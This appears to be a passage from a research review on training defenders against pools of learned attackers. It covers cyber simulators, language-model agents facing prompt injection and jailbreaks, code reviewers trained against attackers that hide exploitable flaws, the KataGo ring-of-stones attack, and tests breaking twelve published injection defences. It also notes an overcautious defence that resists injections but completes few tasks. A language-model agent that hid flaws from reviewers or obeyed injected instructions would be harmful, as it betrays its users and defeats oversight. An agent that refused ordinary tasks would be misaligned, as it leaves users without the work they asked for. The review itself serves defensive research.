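| Hidden skill levels | Selected by score | 0.262 | 0.024 | 256 |
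| Hidden skill levels | Random | 0.208 | 0.113 | 256 |
| Hidden skill levels | All | 0.111 | 0.036 | 784 |
| Colonel Blotto | Selected by score | 0.525 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Colonel Blotto | Random | 0.593 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Colonel Blotto | All | 0.398 | 0.045 | 784 |

Exploitability fell in every row as the pools grew, but it differed widely between pools of the same size. With fourteen policies on each side, random selection left exploitability more than three times as high as selection by score in both games. Part of this difference arose because the random method gave all missing payoffs the same value instead of predicting them. Adding policies to a pool therefore helps much less if the procedure estimates their performance poorly.

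The experiment does not isolate the effect of adding attackers, because the defender's pool grew at the same rate and every round added another best response. By the end, each pool also contained two-thirds of the game's strategies. A pool of trained networks could cover only a much smaller share of the possible attacks on a company.

### A network of language-model agents

For a more realistic test, Lanier and colleagues built a simulator in which each machine in the network hosts a language-model agent. The attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. It can add its own goal to the agent's task while letting the task finish normally, or redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but is easier to detect. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to others. The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut it off from the network.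 The attacker cannot see resets, so it has to probe an agent to learn whether it still has control.

This test used fixed pools of seven policies per side, and the researchers had already simulated 36 of the 49 pairings. Their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of the 13 remaining pairings. A version that chose pairings at random needed four, and its exploitability was about 21,100, 18,800 and 15,700 after the first, second and third, in the game's payoff units. In CyGym, with six policies per side, the method also did best when it could simulate only a few pairings. In Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated any pairings did about equally well, because random variation between runs was larger than the differences between policies.

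These figures cover only the policies in the pool, so a defence that scores well has worked against at most seven attackers. The simulator also does not model the wording of an attack. An attacker chooses a target, a goal and a method, and each agent is either benign or malicious. So the results are evidence about where to place limited defences in such a network, but not about whether a language model would resist a cleverly written injection.

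### From simulators to real networks

None of these experiments varied the number of attackers while holding everything else constant. Researchers could do this in CybORG by training the same defender for the same number of episodes against B-line, against Meander and against both, then testing all three versions on RandomMeander and on a newly trained attacker.

Even a clear result would apply only to networks like the one in the simulator, because changing the network can lower a defender's score more than changing the attacker. Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers. Over 100 turns against Meander, the score of the seven voting policies fell from −19.8 to −46.2. On the original network, they scored −26.3 against a different attacker, RandomMeander. After the swap, the defenders were probably placing the wrong decoys, because decoys work only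 on certain operating systems. Adding new routes between machines, which the researchers consider a more realistic mistake in a simulator, lowered the voting policies' total score by only 26%.

The Cardiff defenders were even more fragile. When Ramamurthy and Dhir changed the order in which the simulator listed the machines, but kept the same network and attackers, the defenders' scores fell from −13 to −699 against B-line and from −16 to −521 against Meander. Ramamurthy and Dhir's own defender represents the network as a graph, so the order didn't affect it, but it was weaker than the Cardiff defenders on the original list.

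With a fixed training budget, adding networks leaves fewer episodes for each one, just as adding attackers does. Ramamurthy and Dhir gave each defender about 20,000 episodes, spread over between 4 and 1,024 networks. Their best version had an average score of −34 with four networks and −178 with 1,024, where it had about 20 episodes per network. The tests changed along with the training, so some of the larger sets may have been harder.

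Scripted attackers also become less useful as networks grow. On a network of 1,000 machines, the same version scored −2.4 against Meander, much better than its −20.5 on the original network of 13. But 100 turns are far too few for Meander to work through so many machines. Even B-line successfully attacked the operational server only 23 times in 50 episodes. Ramamurthy and Dhir acknowledge that good attackers for large networks are hard to design.

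Training on a copy of a real network would avoid many of these simplifications, but it is slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a project in which one episode on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a million episodes run one after another would take 38 years.

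## Attacker pools for language-model agents

Pahwa and colleagues compared one learning attacker with four on the same training budget. Their language-model attackers hid security weaknesses in changes to a program, and defenders reviewing the code tried to find them. Training with four attackers produced a better defender, but the number of defenders also rose from one to four, and most of the improvement came with a different rule for assigning credit.

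### How two language models train against each other

What the attacker writes depends on the task. Pahwa and colleagues have it edit program code. Zhang and colleagues have it write text that the simulator places in an email, a web page or another tool result. Pan and colleagues have it rewrite a harmful request so that a team of agents is more likely to comply.

An untrained attacker rarely succeeds, so it has little to learn from. All three groups therefore first train it to imitate examples. Zhang and colleagues collected 3,995 successful attacks by two other language models, and Pan and colleagues prepared about 4,000 examples that include the reasoning behind each attack. Pahwa and colleagues also required the attacker to produce valid code changes in at least 25% of its attempts before co-training could begin, and it reached 70%.

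Zhang and colleagues judge each attack with fixed rules that inspect the defender's tool calls and the final state of its files and accounts. The rules check separately whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task, because a defender can complete a purchase and also leak a phone number.

Pahwa and colleagues run the changed code and try a known exploit on it. They compared this method with a program that only reads the code. Across 600 changes, the program raised a false alarm on 35 of the 191 where the exploit failed and missed 19 of the 409 where it worked. An attacker rewarded according to this program's results could earn reward for weaknesses that nobody can exploit. Running code can't show whether a chat answer is harmful, so for that task they use a second language model with frozen weights as the judge, and different judges for the final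 test.

The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect in that situation, from the judge's reward. If the difference, called the advantage, is positive, the algorithm makes every token (a word or part of a word) that the learner wrote slightly more likely. If it is negative, the algorithm makes them slightly less likely. Text from the opponent or from a tool affects what the learner writes next, but the algorithm doesn't train the learner to reproduce or avoid it.

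Pahwa and colleagues avoid the expense of training eight complete language models by keeping one frozen base model and giving each attacker and defender its own small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. Each adapter has about 0.1% as many parameters as the base model, so four attackers and four defenders fit on a single machine with four GPUs.

### Four attackers and four defenders in code review

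Each round of this game has five steps:

1. The simulator picks an application, a development task and a class of weakness. In 70% of rounds the attackers have to hide a weakness of that class, and in 30% they have to make a harmless change of similar size.
2. Two of the four attackers edit the code, both for exactly the same situation.
3. An isolated container builds and runs each version, checks that it does the task and passes the tests, and tries the exploit.
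4. All four defenders, with their weights frozen, review each change and report how confident they are in their verdicts.
5. The algorithm updates the two attackers. Two defenders then learn from the saved changes while the attackers stay frozen.

The attacker's reward is

$$R=F\,(1-q),$$

where q is the average confidence that the four defenders place in the correct answer. F is 1 if the change passes every check in the third step and 0 otherwise, so broken code earns nothing however well it hides a weakness. Defenders earn more for confident correct answers and lose reward for false alarms. The harmless changes also come from the attackers, so a defender can't succeed by learning to recognise code that a language model wrote.

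The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed changes that the defender flags and the share of harmless changes that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. They tested each defender on the application used in training and on four others written in programming languages not used in its training.

| Training | Training application | Unseen applications |
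|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Public examples of security flaws | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Frozen attacker | – | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four defenders without co-training | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Four of each, ordinary credit | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Four of each, full method | 87.0% | 64.8% |

On the unseen applications, the full method scored 3.4 points higher than the single attacker-defender pair. Increasing from one of each to four of each added 1.1 points, and the new credit rule added the other 2.3.

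The new rule uses the baseline described earlier, the other attacker's reward in the same situation, whereas ordinary credit uses an average over many unrelated situations. Pahwa and colleagues illustrate this with two attackers whose rewards are 0.32 and 0.68. Each reward is the baseline for the other, so the advantages are −0.36 and +0.36. If the average over all situations were 0.30, ordinary credit would give advantages of +0.02 and +0.38, and the algorithm would reinforce the poorer disguise only because the situation was hard for the defenders.

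The gain of 2.3 points is statistically significant. Pahwa and colleagues compare each alternative only with the full method, so they do not separately test the 1.1-point gain from the larger groups. Their other comparisons have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6 points. If the standard error is similar here, the 1.1-point gain is about two standard errors, so a real effect is likely but not established.

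Even if the 1.1 points are real, extra attackers may not be the cause. The larger groups also give the researchers four defenders to choose from. In addition, the attackers have to deceive four reviewers instead of one, which could make the attackers better training partners. Four defenders that never took part in co-training reached 62.2%, only 0.3 points below the score for four attackers and four defenders with ordinary credit. Pahwa and colleagues did not try more than four of each.

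The credit rule needs at least two attempts at the same situation, but a single attacker can make both. In the version mentioned earlier, where each attacker in the pool tried 250 situations twice instead of 500 once, accuracy was 62.4%. A lone attacker with the whole budget of 2,000 attempts could try 1,000 situations twice each, so it would not have to practice on fewer different situations. The main comparison has no such run, so the pool's advantage over a well-trained single attacker may be smaller than 3.4 points.

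In a harder test, a larger defender, with nine billion parameters, had to find real published vulnerabilities in whole code repositories. The version trained on public examples found 10 of 172. The totals across the three difficulty levels were 14 for the single attacker-defender pair, 16 for four attackers and four defenders with ordinary credit, and 18 for the full method. The order is the same as before, but differences of two vulnerabilities are weak evidence.

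False alarms would make all these defenders less useful. On the training application, the full method flagged 84% of flawed changes and 10% of harmless ones. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the changes in a real project were flawed, only 30.7% of the method's alerts would be correct, falling to 7.8% if 1% were flawed.

### More variety with the same four attackers

All four attackers start with identical weights, unlike the robot attackers of Vinitsky and colleagues, which start with different random weights. At first they differ only because language models generate text partly at random. Training reinforces these differences, and the correlation between two attackers' rewards in the same situation falls from nearly 1 to 0.60.

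The tournament described earlier helps keep the attackers different from one another. Pahwa and colleagues describe each disguise along six dimensions, such as the stated purpose of the change and how widely it spreads through the code, and the tournament's bonus for being different is based on these dimensions. With the number of attackers held at four, removing both this bonus and the tournament's removals of attackers lowered accuracy on unseen applications by 1.2 points and reduced the attackers' coverage from 5.4 to 3.2 of the six dimensions.

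The variance formula given earlier suggests that the loss did not come from less reliable feedback to the attackers. With two attackers per situation, the variance of the advantage is 2(1 − ρ) times the ordinary variance, where ρ is the correlation between their rewards. When the attackers became more alike, ρ rose from 0.60 to 0.86, so this factor fell from 0.80 to 0.28. The attackers' feedback became less noisy but the defender was worse, which supports the researchers' view that the loss came from reduced variety among the attackers.

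How the tournament creates a replacement matters much less. Copying a strong survivor, instead of altering it or blending it with another, made the result only 0.3 points worse, which was not statistically significant.

Broadening the training material helped more than either change to the attackers. When Pahwa and colleagues added six applications and five classes of weakness, still with four attackers, accuracy on unseen applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 69.0%, was in finding missing permission checks. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with a programming language, because one of the test applications now shared its language with three of the training applications. The simulator assigns each class of weakness and the attackers learn only how to hide it, so a larger pool of attackers cannot add a class that is missing from the simulator's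 list.

The same method also trained a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model give harmful answers. Here the attackers rewrite harmful requests, and the defenders decide which prompts to block. The test used a fixed set of 1,725 prompts, plus 250 harmless ones to measure needless refusals.

| Filter | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
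| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four of each, ordinary credit | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Four of each, full method | 4.6% | 3.8% |

This time the larger groups account for 2.3 of the 3.6 points between the single pair and the full method, and the credit rule for 1.3, so each one's share depends on the task. The gain came with almost no increase in refusals, but the extra defenders could again explain part of it. The fixed prompts were also an easier test than attacks from a trained opponent. Prompts from the method's own attackers got past WildGuard, a publicly released filter, 27.8% of the time after training, up from 12.4% before. The full method let 9.3% of those prompts through, twice its rate on the fixed set.

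### Older attackers and older defenders

Another way to give a defender more opponents is to save earlier versions of one attacker. ARLAS, a method for web agents from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), does this for the defender only. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the defender practises against current and earlier attackers, while the attacker always faces the newest defender. Their own method, CoER, gives both sides older opponents. The designs differ in whom each side meets during training:

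| Method | The defender meets | The attacker meets |
|---|---|---|
| Pahwa and colleagues | Four learning attackers | Four learning defenders |
| ARLAS | The current attacker and earlier ones | The current defender |
| Zhang and colleagues | The current attacker and four saved ones | The current defender and four saved ones |
| Pan and colleagues | Attackers within the same system | A team of defenders |
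| Wallace and colleagues | One learning attacker | Many learning defenders |

In CoER, 40% of the attacked episodes pair the current attacker with the current defender. Another 25% pair the current defender with a saved attacker, 25% pair the current attacker with a saved defender, and 10% use fixed attack templates. The training process regularly replaces the saved copies, favouring those that have earned high rewards across all seven task areas, which include banking, travel and shopping.

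To test what the older opponents contribute, Zhang and colleagues trained four versions. They then had one frozen attacker from their own training try to manipulate each defender in 1,187 cases. A safe completion is a case where the defender finishes the user's task and the attack fails. The last column shows how often each version's attacker succeeded against an untrained defender.

| Side with older opponents | Attack success | Safe completion | The attacker's own success |
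|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Defender only, as in ARLAS | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Training the defender against more attackers prevented six successful attacks out of 338, which is no evidence of an improvement. Training the attacker against more defenders prevented 11 and also produced a noticeably stronger attacker. Using older opponents on both sides prevented 25.

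Each row comes from a single training run, so even the difference of 25 could be luck. Repeating the test three times with the same trained models gave similar figures (averages of 28.1% without older opponents and 25.8% with them on both sides), which rules out an unlucky test but not an unlucky training run. The defenders also got different amounts of practice. Only current models learn, so when an attacker spends half its episodes with saved defenders, the current defender learns from only half of the attacked episodes. It still did as well as the others, which suggests that a better attacker can make up for less practice.

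Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of their attacker against saved versions of the defender and found that later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. This may explain why older attackers added so little. If the newest attacker can already do everything its predecessors could, the defender can learn little more by training against them. Saved copies should matter more when an attacker forgets old methods as it learns new ones, as in the cycling games described earlier.

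### Turning attacks into demonstrations

The largest improvement in CoER comes after co-training. Zhang and colleagues run the saved attackers against two stronger language models, keep the episodes in which those models resist the attack and finish the task, and train the defender to imitate them. Across the three repeated tests, this reduced attack success from 25.8% to 0.2% and raised safe completion from 54.8% to 76.2%.

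To test whether the trained attackers contributed to this, they collected a second set of demonstrations with fixed attack templates. Both sets had 5,760 demonstrations from the same two models, and they gave each set to an untrained defender and a co-trained one.

| Defender before imitation | Attacks in the demonstrations | Attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed templates | 15.0% | 59.0% |
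| Untrained | Trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed templates | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Co-trained | Trained attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% |

Trained attackers clearly produced better demonstrations than fixed templates. No version used demonstrations from a single trained attacker, so the comparison doesn't show that several trained attackers are better than one.

The test attacker also came from the same training run as the attackers behind the demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two tries each, at least one attack succeeded in 5.0% of cases, up from 0.3% after the first try. So testing with one try by one attacker missed most of the weaknesses that the four could find.

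An attacker from outside CoER did much better than CoER's own. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the attacks, they succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained defender, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the demonstrations. The demonstrations had nearly eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker but prevented only 16 of the 150 that remained on AgentLAB. They also raised safe completion there from 70.4% to 77.1%. Many of the tools and tasks were familiar from training, although the attackers' goals were new.

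The results on InjecAgent, a benchmark of fixed injections, were closer to those on the original test. With a standard prefix that tells the agent to override its instructions, the attack success rate fell from 17.4% after co-training to 2.0% after the demonstrations. The defender therefore seems to have learned from the demonstrations to resist the methods of CoER's attackers and common fixed injections, but much less about resisting the attacks that GPT-5.4 devised. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and defender share a base model and that attackers built on other models might expose different weaknesses. A pool with several base models would test this and add variety that copies of one attacker cannot.

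CoER did not reduce the defender's overall usefulness on ordinary tasks. With no attack, the untrained defender completed 77.9% of tasks and the final one 80.5%, but the effect varied by type of task. In a separate evaluation without attacks, the number of banking tasks completed fell from 15 to 11 out of 16, while shopping tasks rose from 7 to 12 out of 20. Under attack, safe completion of travel tasks fell from 82.1% to 67.1% after the demonstrations, although attacks succeeded no more often than before.

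A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. Zhang and colleagues tested another defence, a published model trained against evolving jailbreaks in conversation. Injections succeeded against it only 2.4% of the time, but it completed just 7.6% of the tasks when nobody was attacking.

### Several attackers in one system

Pan and colleagues' method, AdvEvo-MARL, trains attackers and defenders as members of one system of language-model agents that exchange messages. Its attackers can therefore act in the same episode, whereas those in the code-review game work separately. In the experiments, three agents either pass messages along a chain, report to a parent agent, or all talk to one another. Pan and colleagues do not state how many attackers they used in training, and they did not vary the number.

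Training against learning attackers instead of a fixed pool of recorded attack prompts lowered attack success by 12% on NetSafe, a test that gives one agent in the team a malicious personality. The difference was marginal on two other tests, which tamper with the agents' messages or the user's instructions. Training the defenders together instead of individually brought another 12% gain on NetSafe.

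The attackers' prompts became less like the original ones during training, with some reversals. Pan and colleagues suggest that this growing variety made the defenders more robust. Variety and robustness changed over the same period, but so did the amount of training and the attackers' skill, so variety may not have been the cause.

Their credit rule resembles the one in the code-review experiment, but as written it cancels out the reward for a successful attack when attackers work together. Each agent's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its own side in that episode. The published formulas reward an attacker based on whether the whole system's final answer is harmful and add a small term for correct formatting, so all the attackers in an episode share the same result for the attack. Suppose an attack succeeds and two attackers each earn 1 for it, but only one also earns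 0.5 for formatting. Their average is 1.25, so their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, the same as if the attack had failed. A single attacker's advantage would always be zero. The actual program presumably works differently, since the attackers evidently changed during training. The code-review method avoids the problem because its attackers make separate attempts that can succeed or fail independently.

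The final tests used only the three existing attack methods, none of which learned to exploit the trained defenders. When all three agents could talk to one another and the attack altered the user's instructions for a coding task, it succeeded 34.9% of the time against the untrained seven-billion-parameter models and 14.9% of the time after training. The rate was almost as low, at 17.9%, for an untrained team with an extra agent to inspect its messages. Judging the trained agents by their final answers alone also overstates their safety, because on average 40% of them behaved unsafely at some point in the conversation, compared with 61% before training.

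Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. Accuracy in mathematics, science and programming fell by at most 3% for the smaller models and rose slightly for the larger ones. Defenders trained with learning attackers did up to 4% better on these tasks than those trained with recorded attacks.

### One attacker against many defenders

OpenAI has published the most detailed account by a developer of training a commercial model against an automated attacker. The training uses one attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues want GPT-Red to produce many kinds of attack by itself, so that a developer can keep training against it without a collection of specialised attackers. This is the case described earlier of one attacker with ten attacks instead of ten attackers with one each.

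Their early experiments show how hard that is to achieve. With a single defender to practise on, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that resisted different attacks encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which showed that the attacker had learned to adapt its approach to its target.

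Varied defenders can thus make one attacker more varied. This fits the CoER experiment, where older defenders improved the attacker more than older attackers improved the defender. It is also a reason to doubt that the number of attackers explains the gain in the code-review experiment, where each attack had to get past four defenders. However, Wallace and colleagues did not compare a final defender trained against one GPT-Red with one trained against several, so their preference for a single attacker is untested too.

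The developers put far more resources into their one attacker than the academic groups could. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They also adapted existing training tasks in web browsing, email, coding and image reading so that the attacker could insert text or pictures into them. This increases the number of situations and the effort per attacker but keeps the pool at one attacker.

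OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every main model since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attempts in tests on attacks, datasets and task areas left out of training. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 when it could practise on the model it was attacking. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human competitors wrote for that event, except in one case that the researchers consider a grading error.

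These figures measure how GPT-5.6 performs but not how much of its robustness comes from GPT-Red, because successive models also differ in size, data and other training. In addition, competition entrants wrote their attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

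## Attackers trained after the defender is finished

Attacks written for an earlier model are a weak test of a new one because they weren't designed to exploit its weaknesses. An attacker introduced after training can study the finished defender, while a co-trained attacker adapts to one that is still changing. During co-training, the defender's next update may remove a weakness as soon as the attacker finds it, and the attacker usually stops learning when the defender does.

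Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, show why a frozen defender is easier to attack. Let T give the probabilities of the next state when the game is in state s, the attacker takes action a_α and the defender takes action a_ν. If the defender's policy π_ν never changes, the attacker faces

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

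Once the defender is fixed, the attacker has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, as with the frozen opponents in PSRO. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed defender realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it to avoid introducing new faults.

Researchers can test a finished defender with three attackers, listed here in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

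- An attacker from another training run uses the same method as the defender's training partners but has never met this defender. Vinitsky and colleagues used such attackers in their cross-play test.
- An attacker of a different kind comes from another algorithm, another base model or a group of people, and may find weaknesses that all the training partners missed.
- An attacker trained against this defender looks for whatever weakness it has. This is the best-response test, which Dong and colleagues used to find the worst attacker for each of their robots.

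A person who practises on the finished defender combines the last two.

### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. These robots had practised against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the robots they attacked.

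In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of games. The new attacker, also playing as the blocker, won 86% without standing up. It lay in contorted positions that made the runner fall over. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the attack depended on the runner seeing the attacker. A blocker that did nothing won less than 1% of games, so the runner was not confused by just any unusual opponent.

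Training the runner further against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over it, so the extra training had apparently fixed one weakness but left another.

Training against the attacker also made the runner worse at the ordinary game. A runner trained only against the attacker lost the ability to play against a normal blocker. One trained against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose by about ten percentage points, to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding new opponents to a pool, and later experiments in the board game Go tested a similar idea.

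### KataGo and the ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and looks ahead before each move. Lookahead is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The attackers could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The first one beat a version of KataGo that played without lookahead by getting it to end the game too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attacker, which lost its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version and produced a new attacker that gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring before KataGo detects the danger.

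The second attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about 14% as many as KataGo's. However, the attacker loses to human amateurs.

This attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who learned its method have since used it to beat both programs. A defender can therefore have a serious weakness even if an attacker that didn't train against it rarely wins.

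In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such a ring. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained new attackers against later versions. The table gives each new attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits and the training it needed beyond that of the attacker it started from.

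| KataGo network | Practice against the ring attack | New attacker's win rate | Additional GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 2,223, from scratch |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 293 |

KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. After the developers added positions from the December 2023 attacker to KataGo's training data, that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Another attacker, which used no ring, had beaten the same network in 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developers added its positions too, it won none of 200 games.

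New attackers did not need steadily more computing to train, though. The one trained against the May 2024 network needed about a quarter of the additional computing its predecessor did and won more often. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the predecessor learned slowly because of its long training schedule and an unlucky choice of method, so the drop in computing doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to attack.

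### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran a more intensive experiment with nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its budget. The defender's training data included games from all earlier rounds, so the final defender had learned from nine generations of attackers.

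With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training with, and it generally beat the earlier ones too. Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against three attackers it had never played. Training for one continued from the last attacker in the series. Training for the other two started from older attackers, without access to the defenders from the first eight rounds.

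| New attacker | Total GPU-days | New GPU-days | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from round eight | 7,337 | 1,005 | – | 59% |
| Started from an early, weak attacker | 1,401 | 1,237 | 81% | 4% |
| Started from the original ring attacker | 2,434 | 211 | 91% | 5% |

The attacker that continued the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The other two did very well at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, but rarely won at 4,096. Nine generations gave good protection against known attackers, and against some new ones when the defender used more visits.

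Training the attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, which Tseng and colleagues put at 5% of the defender's 28,296. However, most of the defender's total went into KataGo's original training. Making it robust, including training its attackers, took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the attacker used still only 21% as much compute as that.

All the attackers in the series exploited rings of stones, which varied in size, position and contents. A person who understood one version could easily defend against the others, but the defender could not. The experiment therefore added generations without adding many kinds of attack, and it doesn't show the effect of a more varied pool. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest PSRO as one way to find them.

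The extra training also weakened the defender's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games.

Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's network design, and an attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also cite ResTNet, a 2024 hybrid of the two designs, which resisted a set of ring positions better than a conventional network but was still vulnerable.

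### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches.

The new attackers received feedback from each defence and revised their attempts. One used reinforcement learning and had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Another used a language model to improve earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per case. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The table shows results for the automated attackers. For defences that work with any model, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table names another model.

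| Defence | What had trained on attacks | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | The model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | The model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | The model | Search | 96% |
| RPO | A protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| Protect AI | A filter | Search | 90% |
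| PromptGuard | A filter | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | A filter | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Not disclosed | Search | 90% |
| Spotlighting | Nothing | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Nothing | Search | 95% |
| MELON, with Llama 3.3 | Nothing | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

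Training against attacks made little difference to the final attack success rates. But Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained on attacks prepared in advance, not alongside an attacker that kept improving. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only creating new attacks during training has produced useful robustness. Of the twelve defenses, Data Sentinel came closest to this, because its detector trained with a minimax objective, and the attacker still defeated it. The results are strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but they leave co-training with several learning attackers largely untested.

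The choice of test attacker also mattered. Of 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, so a developer who used only the search program would have missed some weaknesses.

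Later work suggests that adding the wrong kind of attacks to training can weaken a defender. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers added attacks generated by reinforcement learning to a defender's training. Most of these attacks followed one of two patterns. An unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a study of jailbreaks in which training on a wider range of attack skills improved resistance to new attacks without increasing the amount of training data.

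Where an attack appears also matters. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text a user had pasted.

Some newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better than the twelve defences in the tests described earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on a broad range of attacks. OpenAI counted attempts and Google counted scenarios, so their results do not show which model is safer.

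### Raising the cost of an attack

A defence can be valuable even if someone can eventually break it. Encryption also depends on attackers having limited computing power, and most criminals have little time and money to spend on each target. If training made a successful attack take a thousand times as much time and money, it would stop nearly all of these criminals, but attackers would still succeed 100% of the time in a test that set no limit on either.

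The Go experiments give this argument some support. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing to reach a given win rate after KataGo had practised against the ring attack, and they thought that much more practice might make the computing needed to exploit KataGo impractical. In the nine-round experiment, the defender needed only 282 GPU-days to learn to beat its attackers, while the attackers needed 5,114. A developer who can see attacks and update the defender could therefore make each new attack useless soon after it appears. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep learning while in use, so that attackers would no longer always be the last to adapt.

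The difference in cost helps less if the developer wants to find an attack before criminals do, because the developer then has to pay for the search too. Once an attack is found, other people can also learn it without repeating the search. One of the researchers learned the ring attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. The increase in the cost of finding an attack also has to be large. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day does not provide the kind of security that encryption does.

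To measure the increase, researchers could plot attack success against the attacker's effort. Let S_n(c) be the highest success rate that an attacker can reach with effort c against a defender trained with n attackers. The cost of reaching success rate s is then

$$C_n(s)=\min\{c: S_n(c)\ge s\}.$$

If adding attackers makes attacks take more effort, C_n(s) grows with n and the curve moves to the right. If it removes weaknesses, the curve levels off at a lower success rate, however much effort the attacker puts in. Experiments can only put an upper limit on C_n(s), because an untested method might succeed with less effort.

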